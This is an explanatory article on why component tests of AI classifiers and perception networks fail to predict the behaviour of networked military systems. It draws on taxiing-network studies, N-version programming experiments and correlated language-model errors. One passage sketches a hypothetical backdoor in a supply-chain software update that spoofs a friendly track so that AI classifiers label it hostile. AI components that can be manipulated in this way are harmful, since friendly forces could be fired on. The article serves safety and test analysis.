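# Emergent and convergence effects when AI is integrated into military systems

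## What emergence and convergence mean in a military system with AI

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and that no part shows alone. It matters to armed forces because they are adding AI components to warships, aircraft, air-defence networks and command systems, which already consist of many interacting parts. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. "Convergence effects" is a looser term for what happens when previously separate technologies or components come to depend on one another. The practical worry behind both terms is that engineers can test an AI component, find it satisfactory, and still not know how the ship or network will behave once it is installed.

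### Components, platforms and systems of systems

A component is a part that does one job inside something larger, such as a missile's motor or a program that sorts radar contacts. A platform is the vehicle that carries the components and the crew. Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, write that UK defence buys ships, planes, helicopters and vehicles as complete systems from many suppliers. Each platform therefore arrives with its own information infrastructure and technical architecture, which makes it hard to reuse data or software across platforms. Forces that link these platforms are joining systems that different firms designed for different purposes.

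Engineers call the linked result a system of systems. The phrase sounds self-explanatory but is not. By the ordinary definition a system is a set of parts that together do what none does individually, and as Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, pointed out, a personal computer would then qualify as a system of systems, because its disk drive and processor are systems too. He proposed two criteria, and an assemblage has to meet both:

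- Operational independence. If someone takes the whole apart, the component systems can still do useful work for the people who operate them.
- Managerial independence. The component systems really do run on their own. Their owners acquire them separately and keep them going partly for purposes that have nothing to do with the whole.

A single missile fails Maier's test for a system of systems because its motor, body and sensor cannot work independently. A network of radars, missile batteries and command posts passes if no single authority buys or commands it. It would fail if one body bought and ran everything and removed the redundancy that lets each element work alone. The test does not depend on distance or complexity. Maier holds that an air-defence system under one strong authority belongs to the same class whether it sits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles; distance only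 limits the kinds of connection the parts can have. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in a standard online reference for systems engineers, credits Maier with five "characteristics", including geographical distribution and emergent behaviour, but his 1998 paper classifies systems only by the two forms of independence.

Maier warned that developers of systems whose components are managed independently tend to believe they control more than they do, and so fail to provide for cooperation they cannot command. This warning applies even more to systems with AI components, because the owner of one component can retrain its model without asking the owners of the others.

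The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) has a definition close to Maier's and distinguishes four types by who is in charge. A "virtual" system of systems has no central manager and no agreed purpose. In a "collaborative" one, the owners cooperate more or less voluntarily. An "acknowledged" one has its own manager, objectives and funding, while each constituent system keeps its own owner, budget and development plan. In a "directed" one, the constituents can still work alone but normally serve a centrally managed purpose. According to the guide, the acknowledged type was becoming more common in the department, and most military systems already belonged to a system of systems, whether or not this was recognised. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes the 2008 guide as largely out of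 step with the current technical literature, and a revision began in 2025.

Armed forces test at all these levels. A component test examines one part outside the system it will be used in. Engineers use developmental testing during design to find and fix faults. Operational testing comes before fielding, when typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to establish whether it does its job. A classifier can pass its component tests years before anyone attempts an operational test of the network it feeds.

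### Emergent behaviour, wanted and unwanted

*Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, starts from the systems theorist Peter Checkland's formulation that emergent properties have meaning only when attributed to the whole. Its engineering example is controlled flight. Wings, engines and a control system cannot fly on their own, but flight emerges when designers connect them and the other parts in the right way.

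Many defence writers add surprise to the definition of emergence. Daniel Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, uses a definition in which emergent behaviour is hard to predict from the behaviour of the parts. In slides for a US defence-industry conference, NDIA (2012), the research organisation MITRE requires emergent behaviour to be "unexpected", but notes that others also include expected behaviour. Seizovic applies the word to networked fighting platforms whose many possible interactions set off unpredictable feedback loops, with unpredictable or unwanted results.

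Surprise is a poor basis for defining emergence because it depends on the observer. Axelsson (2022) points out that a phenomenon surprises people the first time but hardly the second. A dangerous interaction between two ships is still an interaction after the crews have seen it. The broader definition is therefore more useful, and it leaves two separate questions about any emergent behaviour: whether anyone wants it, and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

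Holt (2024), an engineer at Boeing, writes that product developers both count on emergence and fear it. In air defence, for example, a network that fuses its sensor data into one picture lets commanders pick the best-placed weapon from the whole force. They can also switch radars on and off selectively, so that an attacker struggles to target any one of them. Maier counts these as emergent behaviours, and they are the reason for building the network. But the same central picture can also produce unwanted emergence, because it makes the force far more vulnerable than independent batteries would be to saturation with information and to a strike on the command centre.

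Giammarco (2018), in *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems*, accordingly treats steering emergence as a design goal in its own right and unwanted emergence as something designers should suppress, which requires finding it first. A slide in O'Halloran (2019), *Irrational System Behavior in a SoS*, states that surprises "ALWAYS" come from interactions, and the example given is a damaged system whose spurious emissions make it look irrational to neighbouring systems. "Always" is a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it fits conditions where many contractors each build one piece.

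### What engineers could have known beforehand

The usual vocabulary here is "weak" and "strong" emergence, and it causes trouble, because authors do not mean the same thing by it.

| Source | Weak emergence | Strong emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Adcock and colleagues | Designers expect it or allow for it, but cannot work out its extent from the parts | Nobody expected it; it appears in simulation, in tests or in service |
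| Axelsson | People can deduce it from the parts, but only by simulation | Nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in principle |
| Holt | Designers can confidently build it in | Analysis cannot predict it in advance |

Suppose engineers run the first simulation of a new drone formation and the drones unexpectedly collide. Under the first scheme this is strong emergence, but under Axelsson's it is weak because a simulation revealed it. The difference matters when planning tests. Behaviour that simulation could have revealed is a reason to run more and better simulations, whereas behaviour that nobody could derive from the parts, even with perfect knowledge of them, would be a reason to think that simulation has a hard limit.

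There is little reason to think that engineers encounter the second kind. Axelsson raises the question of whether it exists at all. Adcock and colleagues hold that "truly unpredictable" emergence is likely in systems of systems, but their example of a property that cannot be deduced from the parts is human consciousness, not a property of a machine. Their comparison with weather forecasting is more helpful. The weather is predictable in theory, but chaos makes forecasts beyond a certain accuracy impossible in practice. A network of ships and missiles is probably similar. Engineers could in principle compute what it will do, but there are more combinations of timing, weather, damage and enemy action than they can simulate. A claim that a military AI system is "unpredictable" is best read in this practical sense unless it comes with an argument for the stronger one.

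Practical unpredictability is already a problem. Adcock and colleagues report the view that the emergent behaviour of a new type of system is virtually impossible to foresee, and that real understanding comes from building several systems of the same type, fielding them and recording what they do. Retraining makes that advice harder to apply, because if the owner replaces a model every few months, the record describes a system that no longer exists.

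### The drone swarm

Swarms are the clearest military case of emergence that designers want. Each drone acts on what it senses and on what its neighbours do, and no central controller dictates the routes. Trusilo argues in the Lieber Institute symposium that individual drones can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. A defender who cannot guess any one drone's next move has more trouble stopping the group. He mentions the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by Halcon, as a system likely to behave this way, but he presents this as a possibility and reports no trial.

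Some of the gain comes from numbers alone rather than emergence. If forty drones set out, each with an even chance of arriving, and the task needs ten of them, the chance that at least ten arrive is above 99.9%, even without any interaction between the drones. This assumes that the drones fail independently. If a single jammer stops either all forty or none, the swarm is no more reliable than one drone. The emergent part is what coordination adds, for instance when neighbours spread out to cover the gap left by a lost drone.

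Several governments have adopted principles that call for military AI to be reliable, understandable or predictable, but a swarm can satisfy such a principle at one level and breach it at another. Trusilo therefore concludes that assessors must state the level at which they judge. They must also choose a level that fits the question. If a commander wants to know whether the swarm will find a radar site, the reliability of the group may be enough. Whether one armed drone will strike a civilian vehicle depends on how that drone behaves, which good averages for the swarm do not show.

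*Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), by the US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson, proposes treating such designs as a separate category. It divides weapons into direct function weapons and emergent function weapons, according to where designers put the governing logic. A guided bomb is a direct function weapon because, once programmed, it contains everything it needs to do its job. In an emergent function weapon, a single device usually can do nothing useful, and its program contains no representation of the overall task. The function appears only when enough devices interact. Byrnes and Olson compare this to ants in a terrarium, where four ants wander about with little interaction but some larger number, perhaps 40 or 400, begin to organise themselves.

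Their worked example is a field of sensors. Thousands of small devices sit in treetops, each with a detector for compounds in engine exhaust. They drift towards any exhaust they detect, so they gather where vehicles do. Once their density passes a threshold, they emit signals that a distant aircraft turns into a map of enemy activity, though the devices themselves have no information about the map.

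Byrnes and Olson expect most weapons to remain direct function designs. They acknowledge that finding a useful emergent behaviour takes extensive simulation, and that a successful design may work in some environments and not in others, so testing and adjustment would continue throughout its life, possibly in combat. They count it as an advantage that a captured device would reveal little, since the reasons for its many parameter settings exist only in the laboratory. For the same reason, an inspector who examines one device learns almost nothing about the weapon. The class remains a proposal by two officers in a professional journal and is not US policy. It is useful here as an extreme case, in which component tests are uninformative by design.

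### Three meanings of "convergence"

"Convergence effects" has no settled definition. In the 2008 guide, "convergence" appears in the title of a US Coast Guard effort, where it means consolidating the service's command-and-control systems. Three other uses of the word matter more.

In the disarmament debate, convergence means that technologies merge. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024), a report by the Secretary-General, describes it as the interaction of one technological field with others, both new and established, and warns of unexpected outcomes for international security. REAIM's *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* (2024), the summary of a session at a summit on responsible military AI, speaks of "hybrid systems" whose impact becomes harder to understand and predict as technologies merge.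 That session dealt mainly with synthetic biology and neurotechnology, but the idea also applies to simpler combinations, such as adding AI to an uncrewed vehicle. The UN report notes that enemies can jam or spoof the links on which these vehicles depend, and that onboard AI could reduce the dependence. It also notes that attackers can insert false data into AI training sets. A vehicle with onboard AI could therefore be less vulnerable to jamming and spoofing but vulnerable to corrupted training data, a weakness that neither the airframe nor the radio had before.

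In US Army doctrine, convergence means a commander's deliberate massing of capabilities from several domains (land, sea, air, space, cyberspace) against chosen points so that their combined effect overwhelms an opponent. The term implies nothing about faults or about technologies merging. Readers who know it from either doctrine or engineering can easily misread the other field's literature.

In the third meaning, components come to give the same outputs, including the same wrong ones. This can happen when they have learned from the same data, run copies of the same model, depend on the same sensor or read each other's results. This use has no standard definition either, and "shared error" is a plainer name for the harmful part.

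The following sections cover the first and third meanings, but not the Army's. "Technology convergence" means joining AI with sensors, data links, cyber tools or missiles in ways that create new capabilities and weaknesses. "Shared error" means the same mistake occurring in several components at once.

### An invented example: three ships

An invented case will illustrate the rest of the subject. Three warships sail together and defend one another against air attack. Each has a radar that produces tracks, which are running records of each object's position, course and speed. Each also has a learned classifier, an AI component that labels every track hostile or friendly. In component tests, each classifier mislabelled 5% of tracks, or ten in every 200.

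A data link carries tracks and labels between the ships, so all three crews see the same air picture. A software planner uses that picture to assign interceptor missiles to the hostile tracks. A human operator approves or refuses each assignment before anything is fired.

Each ship can sail and fight alone. Suppose each also has its own command and receives software updates on its own schedule, while a group commander has authority over the joint defence. The group then meets both of Maier's criteria and is, in US terminology, an acknowledged system of systems. It also has an emergent behaviour that its designers want, in which a ship can fire at an aircraft that its own radar has not yet detected. The same behaviour means that one ship can fire at a friendly aircraft because another ship's classifier mislabelled it.

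The 5% figure describes one classifier tested alone on a set of tracks, with nobody acting on its answers. How often the group would engage a friendly aircraft also depends on whether the three classifiers tend to fail on the same tracks, what the planner does when the ships disagree, and how much an operator trusts a label that three ships appear to confirm. An engineer could calculate that rate from the component tests only if the system had composability, meaning that the behaviour of the whole follows from tested parts and their specified interactions.

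## Why tests of components do not predict the whole

Engineers assume composability whenever they combine the results of separate tests. A missile, for example, works only if its motor, guidance unit and fuze all work. If each works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the missile works about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), and engineers can calculate this without firing thousands of missiles. The calculation holds only if each part receives the same kind of inputs inside the missile as it did on the test bench, and if the specifications cover everything that one part does to another. A guidance unit that passed its tests at room temperature may fail more often beside a hot motor, which would make the 97% figure wrong even though every test result was correct.

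Military test programmes rest on the same assumption. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that developmental testing covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software. It adds that a system that later fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. Live trials are expensive, so they can only sample the behaviour of a system whose parts have already passed their own tests.

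The study committee judges that this process has worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years, but that it was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it. The committee also considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. These are expert judgements, unsupported by failure counts. The case for them depends on the specific ways composability fails.

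### Inputs that other parts change

A component test uses a fixed set of inputs. In service, other parts of the system determine the component's inputs and can make them unlike any in the test set, which engineers call input shift.

In the three-ship example, suppose the planner also sets the dwell, which is the time a radar beam spends on one object. A longer dwell gives a cleaner track. When few objects are in the air, the planner allows long dwells, and the classifiers make errors on 5% of tracks, as they did in testing. During a heavy attack, the planner shortens the dwells so that the radars can keep up with every object. The tracks become noisier, and the classifiers' error rate rises to 20%.

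If 40% of engagements happen under this load, the error rate in service is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%.

That is 22 wrong labels in every 200 tracks instead of ten, even though the radar, the classifier and the planner all passed their tests and still meet their specifications. Even 11% may be too low, because it assumes every engagement has the same number of tracks. If a heavy engagement has three times as many tracks as a quiet one, two thirds of all tracks arrive under load and the error rate per track is 15%.

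Testing the classifier on short-dwell tracks could reveal the problem, but testers first have to know that the planner shortens the dwell, and by how much. The firm that supplied the classifier may never have seen the planner, and a later update to the planner can change the dwell again.

### Closed loops

In a closed loop, a component's output changes the inputs it receives next. The three ships have such a loop if the planner gives extra radar time to tracks labelled hostile. Each friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile then leaves less radar time for other tracks, so the classifiers make more mistakes on them.

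Suppose ten initial errors cause five more in the next radar cycle on average, those five cause 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20. If each error caused at least one more, the total would keep growing until the planner ran out of tracks or the operator stepped in. A component test can measure the initial ten errors but not the factor of 0.5, because in the test the labels don't affect the classifier's next input.

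Loops can also correct errors. A driver who misjudges the middle of the lane usually notices at the next glance. Whether a loop dampens or amplifies errors depends on all its parts together, so engineers have to analyse it as a whole.

### TaxiNet

One of the best-documented analyses of this kind concerns TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The system's feedback loop is simple enough for analysts to calculate its behaviour, although it is not a weapon. A camera takes a picture, and the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, and the camera then takes the next picture from the new position.

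*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examined the accuracy of the TaxiNet network and the safety of the aircraft together. The study used 11,108 labelled images, with positions sorted into five bands (centre, near left, far left, near right, far right) and headings into three. TaxiNet identified the correct position band for 62.39% of the images and the correct heading band for 69.99%.

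They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of the probabilities that the network reports each of the five bands at each true position, and made a similar table for heading. They added simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state, to find the probability of leaving the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) and the probability of turning by more than 35 degrees.

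The tables show that TaxiNet's accuracy depends on the aircraft's position, which the average conceals. When the aircraft is on the centreline, TaxiNet reports the correct band 84.2% of the time. When it is in the far-right band, TaxiNet is correct only 35.6% of the time, and in 24% of cases it reports that the aircraft is centred. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good results on the centreline to training mainly on aircraft that were following the line. The network is therefore weakest away from the centreline, where a mistake does the most harm.

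The paper gives its overall probabilities only as graphs, but its tables are enough to calculate the risk at a single step. If an aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the controller has to turn it back. The controller steers straight on instead if the network reports that the aircraft is centred and straight, or off to the right but already turning back. This happens 17% of the time if position and heading errors are independent, as the paper's model assumes, and the aircraft then leaves the taxiway. The figure is only 1.6% for an aircraft far to the left and pointing left, although the overall accuracy score is the same in both cases.

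The study also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal activity and rejects images that the network has probably misread. About 82% of the images passed. Accuracy on those rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading, and the model checker calculated lower probabilities for both kinds of failure. The same single-step calculation now gives 11% instead of 17%. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model assumes that each new image has the same chance of passing regardless of whether the last one passed, which is optimistic if low sun is degrading all of them.

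The analysis assumes that the images in service come from the same fixed distribution as the 11,108 in the data set. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the analysis depends on this assumption. They divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91.25% for the bright images and 53.87% for the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 time steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and straight.

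| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true value in the dark. Watson and colleagues point out that the pooled table would have hidden the effect of light. The 11% in the three-ship example has the same weakness because it describes a particular mix of quiet and heavy engagements and is wrong for either kind alone.

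The order of the periods matters too. Darkness followed by light is riskier than the reverse, presumably because the aircraft is already off-centre when the light improves. Watson and colleagues' rule for combining periods accounts for this. If the first fails with probability at most *a* and the second with at most *b*, the two together fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), provided that the first period leaves the aircraft in a state that the analysis of the second allowed for. This is the main condition for composability, and the formula does not apply if it is not met.

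Other studies of vision-based taxiing are consistent with this. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the real network with a hypothetical perfect one and found that the failures that occurred only with the real network were concentrated near the edges of the runway. In one case, the network mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway.

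Later work has mostly tried to make the loop safe despite the errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) added a safety monitor that watches the network's estimates. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) had the network output a set of possible positions and allowed only actions that were safe for every position in the set. This lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a method that assumes perfect perception. A safety guarantee for each action would follow easily if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images seen in operation, but in a closed loop the aircraft's actions affect what it sees. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*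 (2026) continue this research. The latter uses learned models of the environment to verify a system with a small taxiing network.

### Accuracy and mission outcome

*Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications*, another chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study (2023), warns that the usual metrics for an AI component in isolation may misrepresent its effect on the whole system. The chapter gives no data to support this warning, which is one sentence long, but the TaxiNet results provide some. Between bright and dark images, the rate of heading errors rose about fivefold, from 8.75% to 46.13%, while the worst-case probability of straying rose about eighteenfold. The comparison is rough because position errors may also have changed, but nobody could have calculated the second increase from the first.

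Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although their effects on a mission differ. Suppose that 20 of 200 tracks in the three-ship example are hostile and that a classifier mislabels ten. If all ten are hostile tracks labelled friendly, half the attack meets no response. If all ten are friendly tracks labelled hostile, the planner assigns interceptors to ten friendly aircraft and only the operator can prevent the launch. The classifier scores 95% in both cases. Ten errors on distant airliners that never came within range would give the same score and do no harm. A component score can therefore understate or overstate how well the whole system will perform.

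### Entangled models

Learned models become entangled when one depends on the detailed behaviour of another, so that changing one model alters what the model depending on it does. This often happens unintentionally, because engineers tune each part to work with the current versions of the parts connected to it.

Suppose each classifier gives its labels a confidence score, and the planner assigns an interceptor only when the score for "hostile" is above 0.9. Out of 1,000 friendly aircraft, the old classifier labels 50 hostile, 20 of them with a score above 0.9. The new classifier labels only 40 hostile, but it tends to give higher scores, and 30 of the 40 are above 0.9. The new classifier does better on its component test, with an error rate of 4% on friendly aircraft instead of 5%. Yet the unchanged planner now assigns interceptors to 30 friendly aircraft instead of 20.

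Entanglement also makes faults hard to locate. The National Academies discuss foundation models, very large general-purpose models that an armed force can buy and adapt to its own tasks. When an adapted model fails, the cause may lie in the original model, in the adaptation or in the interaction between the two, and testers may be unable to tell which. A process that sends a failed system back to an earlier stage works less well if nobody knows which part to send back. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that testers must also check after every fix that nothing else has broken, which is increasingly hard at the pace of current updates.

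### The number of combinations

Testing the parts together is difficult because they can combine in so many ways. Ten interacting agents, whether ships, aircraft or programs, form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more. An eleventh agent adds only ten pairs but more than doubles the number of groups, to 2,036. Schmidt and colleagues write that the task of testing a military network grows exponentially with every new link. That is true if every group must be tested, but the number of pairs grows much more slowly.

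Testers also need many trials of each combination to show that it rarely fails. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. Testing all 1,013 groups this way would take about three million trials.

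These figures exaggerate the problem because many of the 1,013 groups contain agents that never affect one another, and because combinatorial test design can cover the interactions among small numbers of factors with far fewer trials. But they also understate it, because the calculation assumes that the trials represent conditions in service. If the three ships ran all 3,000 trials with only a few aircraft in the sky, the planner would never shorten the dwell, and the trials would provide no evidence about the 20% error rate.

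### What learned components add to an old problem

Much of this is arguably true of conventional software too. Programs that pass their own tests can fail when connected, updates can break features that used to work, and nobody can test every combination. The number of possible combinations is calculated the same way for any kind of component, and autopilots ran in closed loops long before anyone trained a neural network to steer. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warn in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems built and tested in isolation may behave unexpectedly when they interact. They quote a definition that attributes such behaviour to "unanticipated feature interaction", a term software engineers already used for conventional programs.

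Learned components make the problem worse mainly because nobody can fully specify the inputs they require. The designer of a conventional program can usually state what inputs it accepts and have it reject the rest. A short-dwell track has the correct format and plausible values, so it passes every such check, and the classifier labels it as it would any other. To exclude it, the specification would have to require that tracks resemble the training data in every respect that affects the model's output, and nobody knows how to write that down. Free text passed between language-model agents is even harder to specify. According to the National Academies, existing theory also cannot reliably predict how well a trained model will perform in new conditions. An engineer who knows that the error rate is 5% on long dwells has to test the classifier on short ones to learn that the rate there is 20%.

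The effects of a change are also harder to contain in a trained model than in conventional code. When a programmer edits conventional code, tools can list the other parts of the program that call the edited lines, which narrows the search for side effects, though it does not catch them all. Retraining a model can alter its answers to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. Models also have to be retrained regularly on fresh data as conditions change.

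In one respect, though, learned components are easier to combine than they look. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced a 24-layer network with two small tables of probabilities, and the basic method would work for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs for labelled images. For the three ships, the equivalent would be to record the tracks that the planner and radars produce under load, establish what each object was, and test the classifiers on those tracks. The resulting error rates would be valid until somebody changed the planner.

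## Merged technologies and shared errors

A data link lets one of the three ships fire at an aircraft beyond the range of its own radar. The same link can carry a false track from a hacked computer to a missile launcher, or make one ship's mistake look as if all three ships had confirmed it.

### What the links add

A radar 25 metres above the sea can detect an attacking aircraft flying at 100 metres only out to about 62 km, because the Earth's curvature blocks the beam beyond that. If ship A's interceptors have a range of 150 km, more than half of that range is useless against this aircraft.

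The rest of the network closes the gap step by step:

1. Ship B sails 80 km ahead of ship A, so its radar can detect the aircraft up to 142 km from A. Suppose B has used up its own interceptors.
2. The data link carries B's track to A. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 500 metres during a two-second delay, so each message has to include the time of the measurement.
3. The planner compares all the tracks with the interceptors left on each ship and assigns one of A's. Officers could arrange this by voice for one aircraft, but hardly for thirty.
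4. Ship A fires, and B's radar supplies corrections while the interceptor is in flight.

The aircraft needs about four minutes to fly 62 km and nine and a half to fly 142 km, so ship A gains more than five minutes. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) calls sensor fusion a force multiplier because, as in this example, the network performs better than any single sensor practically could. But A's crew now acts on a track that it cannot check with its own radar.

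### From a cyber intrusion to a targeting decision

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes several ways a cyber operation could subvert an autonomous weapon. Attackers can deceive its sensors, tamper with its training data or corrupt the data it receives in service. They can also get in through commercial hardware and software not designed to military security standards, by planting a back door or exploiting an accidental flaw.

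In one possible attack on the three ships, an attacker hides code in a routine update to the commercially supplied software that turns B's radar tracks into data-link messages. The code activates when a friendly helicopter flies low, about 120 km from ship A. It raises the helicopter's reported speed from 70 to 250 metres per second and deletes the signal that identifies it as friendly. All three classifiers read the altered track and label it hostile. The planner assigns one of A's interceptors, and an operator who sees three matching labels approves the launch.

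The attacker did not tamper with the missile, the planner or the classifiers, and each of them worked as specified. If B had not been linked to the others, the same code would have misled only B's crew, which had no interceptors left to fire. B's operators could still catch the deception by comparing the outgoing messages with their raw radar picture, but only if the messages and the picture do not pass through the same software.

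Vignard bases the argument on known weaknesses in other systems, not on an attack on an autonomous weapon. The Stuxnet operation had already destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the weapons his office tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. More autonomy could make an intrusion harder to notice, because operators who are used to an AI component making surprising but useful choices are less likely to see a surprising choice as a sign of tampering. Fusion software has also created false tracks in fielded aircraft without any attacker, so a strange track is weak evidence of whether an attack has occurred.

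Vignard also raises the possibility that an attacker could deliberately set off a "flash conflict", in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The 2025 edition of the United Nations report on science and technology adds that armed forces increasingly rely on cloud computing, and that public clouds in particular give attackers more points to probe.

### How several components make the same mistake

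A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several parts fail that were meant to back one another up. For AI components, the cause is often a shared origin. Three firms may adapt the same foundation model, so that their components share its blind spots. Or they may train different models on the same navy's recordings, which contain no examples of a new type of helicopter. Even models with nothing in common will make the same errors if the radars supplying them all work in the same frequency band and heavy rain distorts their tracks in the same way. Several components may also repeat a single report that reached them by different routes.

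How much this matters depends on how many errors the components share. Suppose the planner treats a track as hostile only when at least two of the three classifiers label it so. Each errs on 5% of tracks. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or 0.7%. If the three classifiers always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the vote achieves nothing.

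Real components will fall between these extremes. In a simple model, some tracks cause all three classifiers to err, and the classifiers err independently on the rest. Each still errs on 5% of tracks overall.

| Share of each classifier's errors that all three make together | Error rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One fifth | 1.5% |
| One third | 2.0% |
| One half | 2.7% |
| All | 5.0% |

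A fifth is enough to double the vote's error rate. The model also assumes that tracks arrive at random, which an enemy will try to prevent. An opponent who discovers a flight profile that all three classifiers label friendly will use it on every attack, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how the vote will perform against that opponent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, a method from conventional software, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the best-known test of that assumption, and it used a missile-defence problem.

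Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

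Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

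The faults came from ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing removes the unusual faults first, which leaves the shared ones.

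Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered one small problem and that most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their courses, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its conclusions.

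Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many agents drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages, by agents from different companies, often failed on exactly the same cases.

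Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, groups of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. The gain came from removing errors that only one member of a group made, and one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting removed almost none of the errors that members shared. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, because two or three of their members had the same fault.

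### Shared errors in language models

The largest body of evidence on trained models concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models using the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to a separate set of 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time among the 71 models and 42% of the time among the 349. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

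Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the random baseline is probably too low. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to make the same errors. These objections apply less to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by three vendors' models on 568 questions about events that came with no list of plausible wrong answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors by individual people typically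 correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

When models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

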